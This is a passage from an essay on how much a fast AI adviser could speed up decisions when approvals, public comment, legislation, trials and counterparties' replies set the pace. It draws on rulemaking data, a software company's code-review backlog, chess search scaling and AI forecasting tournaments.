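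The shop has to decide how sure it wants to be. A common standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and requires an 80% chance of detecting one of the stated size. If *p* and *q* are the shares of visitors who buy at each price, the number of visitors needed at each price is about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

To detect a fall from 3% to 2.5% in the share of visitors who buy, a shop needs about 16,800 visitors at each price, or 33,600 in total. At 1,000 visitors a day, the test takes 34 days.

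| Share of visitors who buy at £44 | Visitors needed in total | Days at 1,000 visitors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,600 | 8 |
| 2.5% | 33,600 | 34 |
| 2.75% | 140,300 | 141 |

Halving the difference the shop wants to detect roughly quadruples the time the test must run. If a human analyst needs a day to design the test and another to interpret it, the project takes 36 days. An AI that does both instantly cuts this to 34 days, making the project about 1.06 times as fast.

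The AI can look at the results every minute, but stopping the test as soon as the difference looks significant makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop checks five times during the test, the chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Statisticians have designed tests that allow for repeated checks and can end early when the difference is large. These save time, but the shop still needs thousands of visitors.

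A good adviser might shorten the wait by measuring something more common than a purchase. Suppose 12% of visitors put the lamp in their basket at the old price and 10% do so at the new one, the same proportional fall as from 3% to 2.5%. The shop could detect this in eight days instead of 34. But people who put the lamp in their basket at the new price may be more likely to abandon it at the checkout, so the shorter test could give the wrong answer. The adviser could also use records of past price changes or combine results from similar shops. Ten shops running the original test together would need about four days, provided their customers responded in the same way.

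Simulated customers would be quicker still, but only as reliable as the adviser's knowledge of the real ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have needed years of trials on real roads. A chess simulation can use the game's known rules, but a simulation of the shop's customers would have to assume how many will pay £44 for this lamp, which is what the shop is trying to find out.

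The time also depends on the size of the business. A retailer with a million visitors a day would have enough for this test in about 48 minutes, although it would probably run it for a full week to include both weekdays and weekends. A shop with 100 visitors a day would need 336 days. Large firms can make much better use of a fast adviser because they can act on its next idea sooner. This may increase their advantage over small firms even if both have access to the same AI.

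Even after a successful test, the shop has to wait to see how its competitors respond. Once the shop charges everyone £44, a rival that reprices on Sundays may stay at £40 for up to a week before raising its price, or cutting it to win over the shop's customers. The 34 days of testing give the shop little idea which the rival will do.

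## Government decisions, approvals and fixed calendars

An online shop can stop a 34-day price test early if it accepts a less certain answer. A government department often cannot shorten its waits this way, because the law sets some of them and others last until a minister, a parliament or a court decides. Outside emergencies, response times will therefore probably limit a fast adviser most in public decisions.

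### The steps of a federal rule

To require a new type of brake on heavy trucks, the US Department of Transportation would issue a *rule*, which has the force of law and is written by an agency to carry out an act of Congress. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the usual procedure. The department publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. If the economic effects are large, it also has to send an estimate of costs and benefits to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that checks rules against the law and the president's priorities.

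| Step | Mostly thinking or waiting? | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal and estimating its effects | Thinking | The staff's speed |
| Sign-off inside the department | Waiting | The managers' other work |
| White House review of the proposal | Waiting | Up to 90 days, or longer with an extension |
| Public comment | Waiting | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Reading the comments and revising the rule | Thinking | The number of comments and the staff's speed |
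| White House review of the final rule | Waiting | Up to 90 days, or longer with an extension |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | Waiting | At least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Challenge in court | Waiting | The court's calendar, often a year or more |

If the White House office used its full 90 days both times and the public had 60 days to comment, the department would wait 240 days before it could publish the final rule. A major rule would then take at least another 60 days to come into force.

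Real rules take much longer than that. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the advocacy group Public Citizen found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance in the government's published agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. An older GAO study of 16 rules found an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated a median of only 401 days, not counting lawsuits, and did not consider this excessive.

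These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Cato reports a median, so the six rules in its data that took more than ten years hardly affect its figure. Public Citizen's figure of two and a half years covers only economically significant rules, which took 41% longer than average according to its report *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*.

In the example above, White House review and public comment take at most 240 of the roughly 913 days in two and a half years. The other 673 pass mainly inside the department. If the department spent all of that time thinking, an infinitely fast adviser could cut the total to 240 days, making the process 3.8 times as fast. If it spent only a quarter of the time thinking, and the drafts sat on somebody's desk for the rest, the process would be 1.2 times as fast. None of these studies separates thinking time from waiting time. The legal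 waiting periods alone do not explain why rules take years, and the value of a faster adviser depends mainly on how an agency spends the time it controls.

Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency first consulted on whether to make a rule at all, twice as long as those without that step. But Legal Planet points out that agencies may use the step mainly for complicated or controversial rules, which would have taken longer anyway.

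### Statutes, European laws and trade agreements

When a plan needs legislation, more people have to agree to it. The Obama administration published its plan for reforming American financial regulation on 17 June 2009, and the president signed the resulting Dodd–Frank Act 13 months later, on 21 July 2010. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it came into force more than 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. The EU's data protection regulation took over four years from proposal to adoption, and companies then had two years to prepare for it. These laws were prominent and contested, and routine ones usually pass faster.

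Trade agreements can take years to come into effect after negotiators finish. In a 2016 study of past US agreements, the economists Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel found that talks took about a year and a half on average, but that more than three and a half years passed from the start of talks until the agreement took effect. If an AI adviser had made the talks instantaneous, the whole process would have been at most about 1.75 times as fast.

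Canada and the EU opened talks on a trade agreement in 2009 and finished them in 2014. They signed it in October 2016, after the regional parliament of Wallonia in Belgium nearly blocked it by withholding its consent. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but several national parliaments had still not ratified it years later. The negotiators had finished their analysis long before, and the remaining steps were votes by people who had taken no part in the talks.

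### Delay by design

Some of these waits are deliberate. GAO says that public comments can improve a rule, help ensure fair treatment of the people it affects, and make the agency accountable for its actions. A small trucking company needs time to hear about the brake rule, work out what new brakes would cost and perhaps call its trade association before it can object.

Legislatures build in similar pauses. In the British House of Lords, by convention, two weekends pass between a bill's introduction and its second reading, the first general debate, and another 14 days before a committee starts on the details. National parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to object that a proposed European law deals with something their own countries should decide. Ratification lets a legislature reject a treaty that its government has already signed.

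Pauses in government decision-making give people time to find mistakes and give those affected a say. A fast AI could take over much of the search for mistakes. In late 2017, Congress passed a large tax law within 50 days of its introduction. The drafters accidentally left out wording that would have let shops and restaurants write off renovation costs immediately, and Congress did not correct this until March 2020. An AI that compared every clause with the rest of the tax code might have found the gap overnight.

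Giving people a say is harder to speed up. An AI might help the trucking company write its objection in an hour instead of a week, and if every affected company had such help, a 30-day comment period might work as well as a 60-day one does now. But the company's owner would still have to learn of the proposal and decide what she wants, and the shorter period would put her at a disadvantage if she had no AI adviser.

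American law already lets agencies act faster when delay would offer little protection. An agency that expects no opposition can publish a *direct final rule*, which takes effect on a stated date unless someone raises a serious objection. If someone does, the agency must withdraw the rule. GAO found 12 major rules of this kind between January 2013 and January 2025, and none received a serious objection.

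An agency can also skip the proposal if it has "good cause", such as a natural disaster. It then usually publishes an *interim final rule* and asks for comments afterwards. Agencies issued 116 major rules this way in those twelve years, citing good cause for 71% of them and requesting comments on 99%. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies frequently changed such rules in response to comments, which suggests that the comments are often useful. But when comments come after the rule, companies may already have bought equipment, such as truck brakes, that turns out to be wrong.

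### AI that drafts rules and laws

Drawing on department records and interviews with six employees, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department should go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

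Even on this plan, Gemini's 20 minutes would be less than a twentieth of one percent of the 30 days. The rest would go on analysis, checking and sign-off. If the department met the target, and AI also helped it deal with the public comments in 30 days, it could publish the final rule after 300 days, allowing 90 days for each White House review and 60 for the public. That would be about three times as fast as the average economically significant rule. Most of this large gain would come from the department doing its own work and approvals in a month, and only a little from Gemini's 20 minutes.

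The department may not be able to work that quickly without doing the work badly. Zerzan told colleagues that the rules need not be very good and that "we want good enough". Employees objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court decisions, and that mistakes could cause deaths on roads and railways. One recalled that the draft produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. More drafts for fewer reviewers would lengthen the queue for approval, just as extra drafts slowed the port director.

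Other agencies have mostly tried AI on the thinking that follows public comment. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* mentions a tool that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to analyse comments. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. People take a long time to sort thousands of comments by topic, so AI could save considerable time. But a comment period protects the trucking company only if somebody who can change the rule considers its objection. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) relays a warning that AI could make the comment process superficial if agencies let it both read the comments and write the replies. She writes for Public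 Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

Using AI may also add work for agencies. Courts have long expected them to disclose the facts and assumptions behind a proposed rule and to explain any computer model they relied on. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a public comment in which his organisation asked an agency 11 questions about AI, including what prompts its staff had entered and how they had checked the results. He thinks agencies probably have to give reasoned answers to such comments. The answers may be hard to find because private contractors develop many of the systems, and the Center for Progressive Reform notes that rules for buying software often do not require the openness that rulemaking does.

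Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies make with AI. If a lawsuit takes a year and a replacement rule takes another 300 days, using AI to save 100 days on the first rule would shorten the expected total time only if it raised the chance of losing in court by less than about 15 percentage points.

In 2025 the government of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI system that would link federal and local laws with court decisions and suggest changes to the laws. According to Telecom Review, the government expected this to cut the time for researching, drafting, evaluating and enacting laws by up to 70%. If AI speeds up only the thinking, a 70% cut requires that waiting for people take up no more than 30% of the process. That is more plausible in the Emirates than in the United States or the EU, because the Emirates' federal parliament is only advisory and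 fewer people can hold up a law by refusing consent.

The figure remains a projection, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. The UAE government has since put less weight on speed. A white paper it presented in January 2026 ranks clear and coherent legislation above faster legislation and keeps an authorised person in command at every critical point, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. As of October 2026, neither the Emirates nor any US agency appears to have published a measured start-to-finish time for a law or rule that AI helped to write. When ProPublica reported the US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with AI, the rule it knew the department had already drafted that way, for the Federal Aviation Administration, was still unpublished.

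### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have measured what happens when drafting speeds up but approval does not. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told each engineer to use AI to double their completed code changes within a year. Hao He and colleagues analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers there in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026).

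The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with enough months of data, the average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI, which the researchers estimated had made developers about 1.46 times as productive, based on comparisons with colleagues in the same month. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the gain came as they used it more. Even the people doing the drafting needed months to make full use of the tool.

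The number of changes across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

Written human review did not get faster either. Before the surge, 90% of changes that received one were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

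This does not seem to have caused obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were not noticeably more likely to fix bugs than to add new features. Hao He and colleagues warn that these measures would miss defects that take longer to appear. They also studied only one company, which put no limit on its spending on AI tools. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites less encouraging measurements from Faros AI, a vendor. Across more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more changes, but their reviews took 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs.

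Some software developers think people should stop reviewing code altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review. Other developers insist that a person must remain responsible for every change.

### How far a ministry resembles a software company

A ministry's internal sign-offs work much like code review. A few senior people with little time check what many others have drafted. If AI tripled the number of drafts that reached them, they might well approve more of them unread, as the company's reviewers did. A minister could also copy the company's solution by letting junior officials or software approve routine matters.

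The company could change its own review rules, but the Transportation Department cannot take away the trucking industry's comment period or the 60 days Congress gets to look at a major rule. Code reviewers also share the developers' goal of making the product succeed, whereas the White House office and the courts exist partly to stop agencies from doing what they want.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in government. A developer can reverse a bad change to a program within minutes, and automatic tests catch many errors before release. The shops and restaurants affected by the 2017 tax law waited 27 months for a correction that nobody seriously opposed. Skipping a careful review therefore does more harm on average in a ministry than in software development, even if officials make no more mistakes than programmers.

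The company's developers submitted about 7,000 changes a month, while all federal agencies together published about 190 final rules a month over the twelve years that GAO studied. So for most ministries, a backlog of drafts is a less pressing problem than the length of each wait. Backlogs could become more pressing if ministries followed Zerzan, who spoke of "flooding the zone" with new rules.

### When governments hurry

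Emergencies are the best evidence that these durations are not fixed. The US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to rescue the banks on 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. President George W. Bush signed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act on 3 October, 13 days after the proposal. Dodd–Frank, which dealt with the same industry after the panic, took 13 months.

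Congress was even quicker in the COVID-19 pandemic. Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, on 19 March 2020, and President Trump signed it on 27 March. Banks began taking applications for its small-business loans a week later. The act required the Small Business Administration to write the rules for these loans without the usual notice. GAO counted 55 major rules that agencies expedited in response to the pandemic, compared with two to ten a year in normal times. The EU also moved faster than usual, taking 89 days to turn a March 2021 proposal for a common vaccination certificate into a signed law.

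So legislators can answer in days if they want to. They did so because they feared the consequences of waiting and had put nearly everything else aside. A faster adviser would not create that fear or free up their time. Treasury officials had written a plan for rescuing banks, called "Break the Glass", in April 2008, but Congress was unwilling to pass such a law until Lehman failed five months later. Had the plan taken an hour to write instead of weeks, it would still have waited until then.

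Even then, the House of Representatives voted the rescue down on 29 September. Share prices fell sharply that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and more generous deposit insurance, and the House passed the amended bill four days after its first vote. An AI adviser might have proposed those concessions earlier, which could have avoided the failed vote, but it is less clear that members would have accepted them before they saw the markets fall.

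Fast advice helps more during a crisis, because people respond quickly and drafting takes up a larger share of the time. If drafting took three of the CARES Act's eight days, doing it instantly could have made the process 1.6 times as fast. Instant drafting could also have helped to fix problems caused by haste. The Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated in 2023 that about $64 billion of the loans to small businesses were potentially fraudulent, although the agency considered this too high. GAO found that agencies were less likely to estimate the economic effects of their pandemic rules.

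Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines, shortened the wait for manufacturing by paying companies to make vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so that production and testing overlapped. The government announced the programme on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December.

Some waits remained for Moderna's vaccine, which the programme supported. Scientists settled on its design on 13 January 2020, within three days of the publication of the virus's genome. Regulators authorised the vaccine 340 days later.

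| Stage of the Moderna vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| From the final design to the first injection of a volunteer | 63 |
| From there to the start of the final trial | 133 |
| From there to the first result on whether it worked | 112 |
| From there to authorisation | 32 |

Design took only three days, so a fast AI could have saved little of that time. The final trial had to run until enough volunteers had caught the disease by chance to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Officials could have shortened some of the other stages, and the strongest argument for AI advisers starts there.

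### Shulman's case for trusted advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, argued in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented most of the harm of COVID-19. Before the pandemic, he said, an adviser could have shown governments that spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention was a bargain. In Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down the first cases, because bad news could hurt their careers. Shulman thinks they could have reported the cases without fear of blame if everyone had known that an honest AI recommended it. He thinks national leaders could also have used AI to see through reassuring reports from lower-level officials.

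The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty COVID-19 test in early February 2020, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Shulman argues that an AI adviser the president trusted would have told him to override the agency. He says it would also have recommended spending at least ten times more on Warp Speed, and told European governments that haggling over vaccine prices would cost them far more than it saved.

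Shulman applies the same reasoning to the final vaccine trials. In a *challenge trial*, researchers infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, which could have provided an answer months earlier. He expects that an adviser would have listed in advance what would delay such trials, including arguments over which version of the virus to use and committees that stopped for the weekend without deciding. It could then have told the president which rule to cancel or which official to replace. Britain did not approve a COVID-19 challenge trial until February 2021, when people were already receiving vaccines. There was also a serious ethical objection to infecting people with a new disease that doctors could not reliably cure, and a faster adviser would not have removed it.

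Shulman's case challenges the premise that an adviser cannot change how fast replies come. If a bad rule makes an approval take three weeks, advice to suspend the rule shortens the wait. But many experts already knew in February 2020 that other laboratories could make a working test. The president lacked someone he trusted who would tell him this plainly, and a good human adviser could have done so. Speed matters more for another part of the proposal, in which AI finds the next obstacle by reading every local report and following thousands of decisions at once, which no human staff could do in the time available.

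His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the sceptics' objection that some questions about society may have no answer until someone runs an experiment, however clever the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so skill is possible, and that knowledge of disease and economics has grown over two centuries with far less effort than AI could provide. This is a reasonable answer about forecasts, but better forecasts would not have shortened the 112 days that the final trial needed.

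Wiblin also doubted that people would listen, since they often distrust reliable sources. Shulman answered that it may be enough if those in power do. A president could use an AI that his own allies had built or checked, and he would want results that voters liked. AI could also make up for the shortage of trusted experts to carry out his orders at every level. But Shulman also said that society may need to do a lot of work before it can verify that AI advice is honest. A leader is unlikely to complete that work in the first week of a pandemic, so he will have to delay using an AI adviser that he does not already trust.

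The most serious objection was that politics is about power. Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and Wiblin asked whether Trump's opponents might have asked their own AI advisers how to delay it. Shulman replied that most of the public and the political elite would be appalled by such a tactic, and that it works only if voters blame the wrong side. He suggested that if even 5% of voters took seriously an honest AI's account of who was to blame, and voted accordingly, the effect on politics would be enormous.

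That reply may be right about sabotage, which few politicians would defend in public. It is weaker where the two sides openly want different things, as they did over how long to keep schools closed, because an honest account of the facts does not settle whose interests should come first. And the voters Shulman relies on would not vote until the next election, whose date is fixed by law in the United States.

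## What an adviser gains by thinking more while it waits

In each round of the port's lease talks, the adviser waits two days for the director's approval and five for the shipping company's reply. If it thinks a hundred times faster than a person, it can do as much thinking in that week as a person could in 700 days. The extra thinking doesn't shorten the wait, but it could be very valuable if it made the next proposal much better than seven days of thought would. Going from seven days to 700 doubles the thinking time about 6.6 times, so the value of the extra thinking depends on how much each doubling improves the proposal.

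Nobody appears to have measured how much extra thinking time improves negotiating advice. Researchers have measured its effect on chess programs, and more recently they have tested AI forecasters, whose work is closer to an adviser's.

### Chess programs with more time

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should take about 64% of the points, counting a draw as half, and one rated 200 points higher should take about 76%. An average club player is rated about 1,500, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), and players of national standard are above 2,000.

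In early experiments with the chess machine Belle, the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that searching one ply deeper, meaning one more move by one side, added about 200 rating points. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine, so each further gain of the same size requires a computer several times faster. Later estimates give the gain from ten times the computing, which also implies the gain per doubling.

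| What the estimate covers | Elo gain from ten times the computing | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 73 |
| The Deep Blue team's own planning figure | 200 | 60 |
| Rule of thumb for the engine Stockfish | 329 | 99 |
| A 2026 engine, going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move | 137 | 41 |

The first two figures come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). The comparison across programs doesn't isolate the effect of extra time, because the newer programs had better software as well as faster machines. The third figure follows from a formula in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that converts rating gains into equivalent speed-ups.

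*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is the cleanest test, because it rates a single engine at different amounts of search. When the engine plays the move its neural network prefers, without searching, its rating is 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which should take less than five seconds on one graphics card, its rating is 3,251. If playing without search counts as one search, the engine gained about 110 points per doubling up to 10,000 searches and 41 per doubling after that.

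The gain from extra thinking may shrink almost to nothing. Uri Blass, writing in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* on a forum for chess programmers, claims that today's top chess engines earn almost no rating points from running twice as fast. He offers no data, but he suggests that they might earn more under rules that allowed no draws. When two players hardly ever make a losing mistake, most of their games are drawn, and extra thinking cannot improve the result.

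Below that level, extra thinking time improves chess play a lot. At the 2026 engine's last measured rate, a hundredfold increase, or two tenfold increases, would add 274 Elo points, enough to score about 83% against an identical engine without the extra time. At the rate for programs from 1957 to 2019, the score would be about 94%. If strategic advice worked like chess, the 700 subjective days would be a large advantage.

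### What a chess program knows and an adviser does not

A chess program has the rules, the full position and an opponent who can be assumed to want to win. It can compute exactly what position any sequence of moves would produce, so more searching corrects its initial evaluations.

The port's adviser does not know the highest rent the company would pay, whether another port has made the company an offer, or which of the company's managers dislike the deal. Suppose the adviser spends 50 subjective days studying the lease law, the company's accounts and everything the managers have said in public. It can spend the other 650 working out what follows from its guesses, but if it has guessed the company's limit wrongly, those conclusions will be wrong too.

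Parts of an adviser's work resemble chess. An adviser can compare every combination of rent, lease length and investment, or check a draft against every statute that might affect it, and longer thinking improves this work until the adviser has exhausted the options. Predicting what the other side will do is a different task, and the best evidence on how much longer thinking can improve it comes from forecasting tournaments.

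### How much of the future thought can reach

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, attribute machines' lead in chess to the slowness of human thought. They argue that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that human performance is already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

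Suppose the shipping company's board will vote on the port's offer on Thursday, and that, given everything anyone could know on Monday, the chance of a yes is 70%. A common measure of a forecast's error is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

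*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

If the evidence available on Monday supports a 70% chance, an adviser that says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.22, and one that says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. More thinking on Monday can remove only the 0.01 difference. The other 0.21 stays until new information arrives, for example when a board member calls on Wednesday to say how she will vote. Narayanan and Kapoor think the part of the error that more thinking can remove is already small for good human forecasters.

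*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that people have often mistaken their own limits for limits of the subject. People's accuracy at predicting protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The comparison is imperfect, because a protein's shape is already fixed when someone predicts it, while a board's vote may depend on something that happens the day before. But the objection is right that people's past accuracy alone cannot show how much of the error is irreducible.

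Better judgement has extended how far ahead people can forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about trained people, so it holds only if superforecasters are near the limit, which is harder to establish.

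### AI against the best human forecasters in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. In the spring of 2026, the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had to answer within the last hour and a half. Metaculus scores a yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals', so zero is a tie and −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability.

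| Tournament | Score of the best ten bots against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Professionals still had the four highest individual scores, but in the spring nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot.

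On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with about $2,000 of computing and data, and it beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers events only about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks people still forecast better over periods of years, though AI forecasters have not been good for long enough to test this.

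A more disputed comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes superforecasters' predictions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. The institute acknowledges that it last collected human predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

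Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute concedes that its 2024 baseline becomes less reliable with time.

A more important objection for an adviser is that, for each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In August 2026, *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared the accuracy of 527 entries with the market's and found that 442 did significantly worse. After allowing for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The benchmark's basic models, without search tools, scored 51.5 when they did not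 see the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, and copying it would have scored 70.9. No prediction market exists for whether a particular shipping company will accept a particular rent, so the port's adviser would have to forecast without that help.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore not failed outright, because the best evidence shows AI matching strong human forecasters but not clearly beating them. The bots closed nearly the whole gap in less than a year, and then the gap changed very little between spring and summer. They may have reached the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, or two tournaments so close together may be too few to show further progress. Even if they have reached it, a fast adviser would get to that level of accuracy much sooner than people do. Superforecasters can take a week and charge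 more than $10,000 for a forecast, whereas the startup FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

### More thinking and better judgement

Speed seems to have helped the bots become good at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, reports that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take the newsletter's author a week. The author works with the forecasting company Preseen. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while a fast AI can look up how often similar events have happened for almost every part of a question. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The gain from this extra thinking comes from existing information that a person would not have had time to find.

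In a more direct test of thinking time, Metaculus also ran two versions of each of eight AI models. The version that reasoned for longer before answering scored higher in all eight pairs.

| Model | Standard reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 | 11.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 |

On a yes-or-no question, GPT-5.1's improvement is roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to 64%. The other two gains in the table are less than half as large. Metaculus does not say how much longer the second versions reasoned, so we cannot calculate the gain per doubling of reasoning. All eight pairs also answered the same questions, so they are not independent tests. The results do show that extra reasoning was still improving these forecasts.

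It improves them only as far as the forecaster's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the port's adviser estimates the highest rent the company would pay. Each attempt has a random error of typically £400,000, and every attempt also has the same bias of £300,000, perhaps because the adviser learned from human writing and overrates how badly the other side needs the deal, as people may do. If *b* is the bias, σ the typical random error and *n* the number of independent attempts, the typical error of their average is

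√(*b*² + σ²/*n*).

A single attempt is typically wrong by £500,000, and the average of a hundred attempts by about £303,000. A million attempts would still leave an error of £300,000, because averaging does not reduce bias. An adviser with half the bias would get down to about £155,000 after a hundred attempts. A fast humanlike AI with human biases can spend its 700 subjective days repeating the same mistake, and the average of its own estimates will not reveal it.

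The chess engine gives a more concrete example of the difference between speed and judgement. A much smaller network, trained to copy the engine's large one, reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move. The large network reached about 3,114 with 10,000, so its better judgement of positions more than made up for doing a tenth of the searching.

Adding more forecasters also has limits. In the spring tournament, adding bots to a combined forecast stopped helping at about ten. Wilson reports that in the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind the best ten. Part of the drop came from including weaker bots, but a hundred copies of one adviser would make even more similar errors than different bots do.

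Developers can reduce an AI forecaster's bias by testing it on past events. They give it only the data that existed before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and try again as often as they like. This doesn't work for people, because they can't forget how an election, for example, turned out. Testing on past events takes a few days, whereas waiting for feedback on new forecasts takes years, but it requires many comparable cases. The port may have records of only a dozen lease talks, most of them with other companies and other managers.

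An adviser also needs conditional forecasts, which differ from the ones in most tournaments. It has to predict what will happen if the port offers a lower rent, and whether that is more likely to bring a deal than a longer lease. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the newsletter thought in 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement.

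Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Ports may tend to cut the rent when talks are going badly, so past talks with a rent cut may have failed more often than talks without one. A forecaster that learned this pattern would predict more failures after a cut, even if cutting the rent always helps. To advise the port, the AI has to work out what effect the cut itself has, and thinking longer about the same records may not be enough to do that.

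### Preparing answers before the reply comes

An adviser can prepare for several possible replies instead of trying to predict one. If the company might plausibly answer each of three successive offers from the port in five ways, the talks could take 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 paths. The adviser would need 5 answers for the first round, 25 for the second and 125 for the third, or 155 in total. Suppose that each answer takes three subjective days to prepare, as in the earlier example, and that in each round there is an 80% chance that the company's real reply is among the five the adviser prepared for.

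| Rounds ahead | Answers to prepare | Subjective days | Calendar time at 100 times human speed | Chance that every reply was among those prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 3.6 hours | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 22 hours | 64% |
| 3 | 155 | 465 | 4.7 days | 51% |
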